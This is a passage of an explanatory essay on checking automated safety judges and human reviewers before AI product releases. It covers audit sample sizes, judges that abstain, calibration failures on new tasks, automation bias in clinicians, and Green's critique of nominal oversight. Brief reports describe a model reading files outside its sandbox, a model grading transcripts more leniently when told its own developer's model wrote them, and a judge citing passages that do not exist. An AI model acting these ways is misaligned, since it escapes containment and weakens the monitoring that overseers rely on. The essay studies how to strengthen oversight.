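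| Largest likely loss | Review pays if the tool misses more than | Clean audits needed to rule that out |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5.7% | about 50 |
| $500,000 | 0.57% | about 525 |
| $5 million | 0.057% | about 5,250 |

The changes that are safest to automate are also the easiest to check. Auditing a sample of 5,250 approvals at $2,000 each would cost $10.5 million. A company with 30,000 automated approvals a year would spend $60 million to review them all, so the audit could be a good investment. The pharmacy might change its chatbot's insulin advice only 50 times a year, so it would need 105 years to collect the sample. It should instead have a person review every such change, at a cost of $100,000 a year.

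The figure of 5,250 clean audits is optimistic because it assumes that the auditors never overlook a harm. If they catch only 70%, like the ordinary reviewers, the company needs 7,500 clean audits. Even with perfect auditors, finding one harm that the tool missed would raise the requirement from 5,250 audits to about 8,300. A new version of the tool may make different mistakes, so clean audits of the old version don't show that the new one is safe.

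Auditing all approvals together can also hide a high-risk group of changes. Suppose the tool misses a serious harm in 0.01% of routine changes but 0.5% of novel ones, and 5% of changes are novel. Its overall miss rate is about 0.03%, low enough for the company to skip review, but its rate for novel changes is almost nine times the level at which review becomes worthwhile. A random sample of 5,250 changes would include only about 260 novel ones and would have a 16% chance of containing no misses. The company should therefore audit novel changes separately and send them to people until it has enough evidence.

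Planting known faults is a quicker check. If 1% of changes contain a serious harm, the tool has to catch about 94% of them to keep q below 0.057%. Catching all of about 50 planted faults would support that catch rate, but the result depends on the 1% estimate being right and the planted faults being as hard to spot as real ones. People can plant only faults they have already thought of, so the company still needs random audits to find the others.

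### Judges that abstain

A tool could help with the sorting by abstaining when its confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this for automated judges that predict which of two answers people would prefer. A cheap model judges the pair first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model judges the pair, and if that model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

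People first label a calibration set, a sample of cases used to decide how much confidence is enough. The software starts with a very strict confidence cut-off and loosens it step by step. At each step it calculates the highest error rate consistent with the labels, and it stops before that rate exceeds the target.

Suppose the pharmacy wants at most 5% of its judge's accepted verdicts to be wrong. Among verdicts with a confidence of 95% or more, 5 of 200 are wrong, or 2.5%. The pharmacy can be 90% certain that the true error rate is no higher than 4.6%, so this cut-off meets the target. With a cut-off of 90%, 12 of 300 verdicts are wrong. That is 4%, but at the same level of certainty the true rate could be almost 6%, so the pharmacy keeps the 95% cut-off.

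Setting the cut-off this way matters because a judge's own confidence is often too high. Jung and colleagues tried trusting GPT-4 whenever it gave its choice a probability of at least 85%. On real chatbot conversations, this covered 95% of cases but reached the target of 85% agreement with people in only 0.1% of 1,000 runs. Their own method reached the target in 91% of runs by judging only 63% of the cases. It also measured confidence better, by prompting the model five times with different examples of people's choices and treating disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt.

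The cases on which the system abstained were harder for people too. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the cases the system judged. A company that sends each abstention to one reviewer will therefore get some answers that another reviewer would have reversed. For important cases, it should ask several people and record any disagreement.

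In a newer system, described in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), models judged whether answers to factual questions were correct. If a model's confidence was low, the system searched the web for evidence and had the model judge the answer again. If confidence was still low, the system marked the case for human review. On a difficult question set, with an error target of 20%, the search raised the share of cases that one of the models could decide from 7% to 82%.

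Average error stayed within the target in every set-up, but the judges decided few cases when the target was strict. With a target of 5%, the largest judge decided 21% of one model's answers on an easier question set and almost none on two harder ones. These judges were small models, well behind current ones, and stronger judges would probably decide more cases. The strictest target Badshah and colleagues tested was 5%, which is almost 90 times the miss rate at which review becomes worth its cost for a $5 million harm. Guaranteeing a rate that low would again take thousands of labelled cases.

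The kind of error also matters for safety. When harm is rare, a judge that confidently passes every conversation can meet a 5% error target. The pharmacy should therefore set its target for missed harms, and set it far below the share of conversations that are harmful.

### Why confidence fails in novel cases

The guarantees in these systems assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The system still met its target in over 90% of runs. But the conversations and the question the judge had to answer were of the same general kind. A company's first product for children could differ much more from its earlier products.

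Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that LLM judges tend to be overconfident even on familiar tasks. Calibration can correct this, but may not work on a new task. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including maths, summaries and computer code. An adjustment based on labels from an old task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for one based on just 16 labels from the new task.

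They also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task using only old labels and unlabelled new cases. If the pharmacy's chatbot starts answering questions about a new drug, and the judge gives every reply a 90% chance of being safe, the replies and scores could look the same whether 90% of the replies were safe or only 40%, so someone who knows the drug has to check some of them. Sixteen checks may be enough to improve the judge's confidence scores, but they are far too few to confirm a low miss rate.

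*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested an approach related to sending every unfamiliar-looking case to a person, and found that it made little difference. The study used small models that choose from a list of options, as a tool for sorting product changes might. Software measured how far each case was from familiar data and treated unfamiliar ones more cautiously. Some unfamiliar cases were easy, while the models answered some familiar-looking questions wrongly with high confidence.

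A better measure of risk, calibrated on several kinds of data, helped more. With a target error rate of 10%, the system exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on changed data, compared with 5 to 15 when it relied on the model's highest probability. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for kinds of change the system has not seen. One of their tests removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. A risk questionnaire has the same problem if none of its categories fits a new product.

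The software was more successful at detecting changes across many decisions. It compared the mix of answers in groups of 50 with the usual mix and detected 95% to 99% of shifts in how often each answer was the correct one. Meta could use a similar check to notice if the share of projects classed as low-risk suddenly rose from 90% to 97%. Such a rise would prompt an investigation, but the check wouldn't identify which projects the tool had misjudged.

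When evidence conflicts, a judge may also confidently pick one side even though it should report the conflict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a rule based only on confidence can't catch this error, because nothing in the judge's own output signals it. The paper proposes a separate controller that decides whether to release the judge's verdict.

A company should therefore add triggers that don't depend on the tool's confidence. The pharmacy could require a pharmacist's review whenever a change adds a medicine, lets children use the chatbot or gives it access to a new kind of record. Staff outside the product team should maintain the list and check a random sample of the questionnaires, because a team that wants to launch has a reason to describe its project as routine.

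### Models that review safety assessments

Companies can also use a model to check the people who write a safety assessment. Before publishing its September 2026 system card, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 check a near-final draft of the section on the new model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 could read many of the company's internal message channels, including most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and could direct other copies of itself to investigate particular points.

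Anthropic asked the model whether the draft contained material misrepresentations or left out important concerns, and asked for a short opinion it could publish. It told the model to avoid discussions of earlier reviews of this kind so they would not influence the answer.

The review called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", and reported that spot-checked figures matched the underlying data. It had three reservations, all about what Anthropic had left out. The card described in detail one incident in which the model read files outside its sandbox, but covered two related observations only as part of wider totals. It also omitted a borderline result on sensitive content and gave an incomplete list of the audit's blind spots.

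Anthropic published the review and agreed with its broad conclusions. It said that it needed permission from outside partners to describe the other two observations, and that it considered neither as concerning as the one it had reported. It had left out the borderline result because the difference was small enough to be due to chance. These explanations are plausible, but readers can't check the first without seeing the observations.

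A model can compare a draft with far more internal discussion than a human editor could read in the same time, so it is well suited to finding concerns that staff raised but the draft left out. It is much less likely to find a danger that nobody at the company had noticed, because it mainly checks the draft against what staff already knew.

The reviewer, Mythos 5, wasn't independent of the assessment either, because it had also helped to run and judge the behavioural audit. If it had systematically missed some kind of bad behaviour there, it could easily have missed the same gap in the draft. The choice of reviewer may matter even more next time, because Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first of its models since Opus 4.7 to grade transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

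Anthropic calls the review an experimental source of extra assurance, and people still made the release decision. Nobody yet knows how often such a review would catch a serious omission, the rate called h in the routing rule. Anthropic could measure h by removing one known concern from each of 20 old drafts and counting how many the model finds. It could also give the same drafts to another company's model and an outside expert, with the same access to internal records.

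## How human review fails and what improves it

Sending a case to a person is worthwhile only if that person often catches what the tool missed. The probability of catching a miss is h in the routing rule, and we assumed it was 70% in the invented example. Experiments with doctors and paid annotators suggest that h can be much lower, and that reviewers can also reject answers the tool got right.

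### The case for leaving people out

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. As models improve, the AI becomes better than people at more tasks.

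Trials with doctors have often had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an answer with citations from an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%, calculated from the paper's counts), so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had copied every answer.

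In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right. Physicians accepted the correction in 110 of these and rejected it in 61. In another 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these.

Accepting more needless objections in order to miss fewer dangers may be a good trade when a reviewer is deciding whether a chatbot is safe, because a needless objection might cause a day's delay and a missed danger might put someone in hospital. It would be a bad trade if all mistakes were equally serious. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, taking into account the risks that human intervention adds. By that standard, a company should compare the harm its system does with and without the reviewer, because average accuracy doesn't measure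 that difference.

Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that lawmakers are inclined to require a human in the loop despite evidence that automation works in health care, transport and other high-stakes fields. Lobel wants legal rules for leaving humans out. Some aircraft makers already let the flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot overrule the system, as Laux (2023) notes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*.

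### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias was a problem long before language models. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their distinction between complacency (relying too readily on a system) and bias (adopting its advice without checking it independently). Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip the check when they have a lot to think about, as a reviewer with a long queue usually does.

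*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise protected them only partly. Reviewers could come to trust an automated judge in the same way after it has been right for weeks.

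A reviewer who checks the tool's evidence can still accept a wrong answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of its citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The samples are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the citations generously. The result still matters for automated judges, which often justify a score by quoting the conversation. Magooda and colleagues saw a judge cite passages that didn't exist, and a hurried reviewer might not check whether quoted passages are real.

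Explanations don't reliably help people resist bad algorithmic advice. *AI Consilium* reports that Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

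Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate after using AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), partly because the AI was wrong in only 120. In 12 of those 120 (10%), the researchers judged that adopting the AI's mistake had made a pathologist less accurate. Harm depends on both how often the tool errs and how often people follow its errors. The pharmacy's judge misses a quarter of harmful conversations, so its reviewers would need to be far more sceptical than those pathologists to keep harm as low.

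*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written in real clinics by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot's output had contained a serious error.

The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher,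 with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also stay green whenever all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the same weakness that limits juries of automated judges. Every physician had already had training in AI, so the gain suggests that training alone leaves room for improvement. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, but awareness is easier to require than a change in behaviour.

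### Judging before seeing the machine's score

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) is the study closest to reviewing an automated judge. In it, 410 paid annotators labelled quotes from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main comparison, a majority of annotators working alone chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When other annotators saw the suggestions first, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them.

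Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds on their own, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident, and one theme, basing decisions on data, became nearly five times as common in their labels. The researchers then treated the assisted labels as the truth and scored GPT-4 against them, which raised its average F1 score from 0.47 to 0.79 without any change to the model.

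The pharmacy could make the same mistake when it validates its judge. Working alone, its clinicians flagged 40 conversations, including 30 of the 50 that the judge flagged. Suppose they see the judge's verdicts first and adopt them in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. They then flag 10 of the judge's 20 false alarms as harmful and leave unflagged 5 of the 10 harmful conversations that the judge missed. They flag 45 in total, of which the judge flagged 40, so its measured sensitivity is 89% instead of the true 75%.

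Anyone whose labels will be used to check an automated judge should therefore label without seeing its scores. Schroeder and colleagues warn that specialists might behave differently from their annotators, who had no special knowledge of the subject. But the mammogram experiment gives little reason to expect specialists to be unaffected by seeing the scores.

The evidence for having people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's is weaker for decisions about individual cases. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 clinicians using a customised version of GPT-4. Those who wrote down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's averaged 82%, and those who saw the AI's first averaged 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw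 the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who wrote their own first.

The AI alone averaged 87%, so in this trial anything that made clinicians defer to it tended to raise their scores. If an automated judge is worse than human reviewers at spotting a certain danger, deferring to it would lower the reviewers' scores. Having reviewers judge before they see the automated verdict also leaves a record of what they thought, which the company needs to find out whether the reviewers or the automated judge are better.

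The tool must not see the reviewer's answer either. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. When the clinician had gone first, the AI's supposedly independent opinion included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A clinician could easily have mistaken this repetition for independent agreement. The simplest fix is to run the tool separately and save its answer before anyone compares it with the reviewer's.

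### Green's argument

Ben Green thinks weak human review can be worse than none. Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued that people can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies still make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person checking it. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

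Suppose the pharmacy knows that its judge misses a quarter of harmful conversations, but releases the chatbot anyway because a pharmacist "reviews every update". The pharmacist gets a one-page summary and ten minutes for each review. If a customer is hurt, the pharmacy can point to the pharmacist's signature, even though the pharmacy chose the judge and decided how much information and time the pharmacist got.

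Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes research in which including a human made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate, which supports part of this argument. Laux cites evidence that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. That extra trust is misplaced if the reviewer can't find the system's errors.

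Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and get democratic approval.

Laux agrees that the solution lies in how institutions are designed, but notes that researchers still dispute how strong these biases are and that no general estimate of reviewers' reliability exists. It is possible to collect evidence that oversight prevents deaths and injuries, but much harder to show that a reviewer protects fairness or fundamental rights when people disagree about what is fair. A written justification in such cases could create an illusion of certainty.

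Another reply is that catching errors is only one of the jobs a person might have. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers should specify which role the human plays and stop placing people in the loop carelessly. Someone who hears customers' complaints, or who is accountable for a release and must be able to refuse it, can be useful without improving the tool's accuracy. But a company that makes someone accountable without giving them the power to refuse has done what Green describes.

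*The Human Oversight Fallacy* takes the middle position that oversight is still a necessary safeguard but gives only an illusion of control unless its conditions are explicit. Green's argument is strongest when a company adds a reviewer to justify a tool it wouldn't otherwise dare to use. It is much weaker if the company has measured what the reviewer catches and would withdraw the system if the reviewer caught too little.

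### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who rely on a tool may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that began using AI to spot growths at the end of 2021. Researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI. The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* reports that the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of those performed before AI became routine and 22.4% of those performed afterwards.

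This was an observational study, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. The Hospitalist reports that the decline was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre tends to do less well after an unusually good period.

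Judging whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous is also a different skill from scanning a video for growths. But it too needs practice, and a clinician who reads only the judge's summaries gets none. A sensible precaution is to have reviewers score a random sample of full conversations every month without the tool. The company already needs such a sample to correct the judge's defect rate, and can also use it to check whether its reviewers are becoming less accurate. It is unknown whether monthly practice is enough to preserve the skill.

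### Time, pressure and power

Automation saves a company time only if people check less than they used to. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that a general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself, so proper oversight requires the same time, attention and expertise the model was supposed to free up. According to Hindi's *Green* (2025), Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

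Clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they judged first. At that pace, a manager who approves forty recommendations in a morning would need more than seven and a half hours to review them. A release recommendation may take less time than a diagnosis, or far more, so a company should time some careful reviews before it sets a quota. It can then have reviewers check a random sample, so that each case gets enough time. In four hours, a reviewer could examine 20 cases properly at the clinicians' pace, or glance at 120 for two minutes each. The company would learn more from the 20 if the glances miss most of the errors.

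Commercial pressure is harder to measure. Colleagues notice a delayed launch that week, but nobody sees the injury that the delay prevented. METR raised a related concern that employees might have felt pressure to give reassuring answers in Anthropic's staff survey. Laux suggests rotating outside auditors so that they depend less on pleasing one client, though this gives each auditor less time to learn how a system works.

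*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. This means the overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the case, be able to act on their own judgement, and want to prevent the harm. The OpenAI testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update lacked the power to change the outcome, and better training would not have given it to them.

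*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need, and calls review without these "fictional human oversight". A company could start by counting how many launches its reviewers have delayed and finding out what happened to those reviewers' careers afterwards. If reviewers delayed none of 200 launches, all 200 may have been safe, but the company should check. The case for giving reviewers the power to stop a launch rests on this kind of reasoning, and no trial has tested it. A reviewer who fears blame for every failure might also use the power too often.

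Another common proposal is to require written reasons, which Green treats as a remedy that researchers still need to test. If reviewers have to explain themselves only when they overrule the tool, agreeing is quicker, which could strengthen automation bias. The pharmacy should therefore also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements. Each reason should cite something in the conversation, such as the dose the customer mentioned, because anyone can write "looks safe" without reading the conversation.

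### Reading harmful material

Some reviewers spend their days reading about suicide, abuse or violence. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said disturbing posts had damaged their mental health. People who review chatbot conversations read similar material, but few studies have measured how often it harms them.

Automated judges reduce the total amount of harmful text that people have to read, but they increase the share of harmful text in a reviewer's queue. Suppose a judge of self-harm content has the same error rates as the pharmacy's judge. Someone reading conversations at random would find a harmful one in every 25, while someone reading only the flagged ones would find three in every five. Exhausted reviewers may start skimming, so their welfare affects the quality of the review.

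Adding random conversations to the review queue makes the work less intense and reveals harms that the automated judge missed. Companies can also limit reviewers' daily hours, rotate staff and offer counselling, and Microsoft's red team recommends letting testers step away. These protections are reasonable, but there is little evidence on how well they work for people reviewing model outputs.

### Planting mistakes

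A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes secretly inserting mistakes into the AI's output. A user who recognises and rejects the mistakes passes the drill.

The pharmacy could take 20 conversations that a panel of clinicians considers dangerous, mark them "safe" as if the judge had passed them, and mix them into a reviewer's queue. If the reviewer catches 14, the estimated catch rate h is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Repeating this drill for several months would narrow that range. The planted mistakes would have to be as subtle as real ones, as with faults planted to test a tool, and the pharmacy would have to remove them before calculating a defect rate.

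Drills of this kind are a proposal, but the mammogram experiment and the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 used the same technique and show that it can measure reliance. They don't show whether repeated drills make people more careful. Staff who know about the drills may check more cases properly, or they may learn to spot only the kind of mistake that the company plants.

### From clinics to release committees

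Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and Green's comes from public administration. It applies most directly to someone checking an automated judge's verdicts one at a time, because that person, like the radiologists, sees each case alongside a machine's suggestion. Green's argument about blame also fits companies fairly well, since a firm can shift blame to a reviewer as easily as an agency can. Democratic approval has no obvious equivalent inside a company, though a regulator could demand the same evidence.

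Release committees have hardly been studied, and their task differs from a radiologist's. They make a few large decisions as a group, often with no correct answer that anyone could check later. They may have hours for one decision, so overload is less of a danger. But they usually see a summary instead of the conversations, so they can't notice mistakes that appear only in the transcripts.

Laux points out that individual biases may cancel out when a group combines its members' judgements. That works less well if everyone has first read the same 2% defect rate. Each member could instead read 20 random conversations and write down their view on whether to release the system before seeing the rate or hearing from the chair. This adapts a method that has had mixed results in medicine, so companies should test it before relying on it.

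Researchers could test whether reading transcripts first helps committees notice a false defect rate, using files from past launches whose outcomes are known. They could lower the reported defect rate in some files, leave in transcripts that contradict it, and count how many committees notice. If half of ordinary committees noticed, and 80% of those that read transcripts first did, a reliable comparison would take about 40 committees of each kind. No single developer has that many, so several companies would have to take part, or researchers would have to recruit experienced staff to form committees for the experiment.
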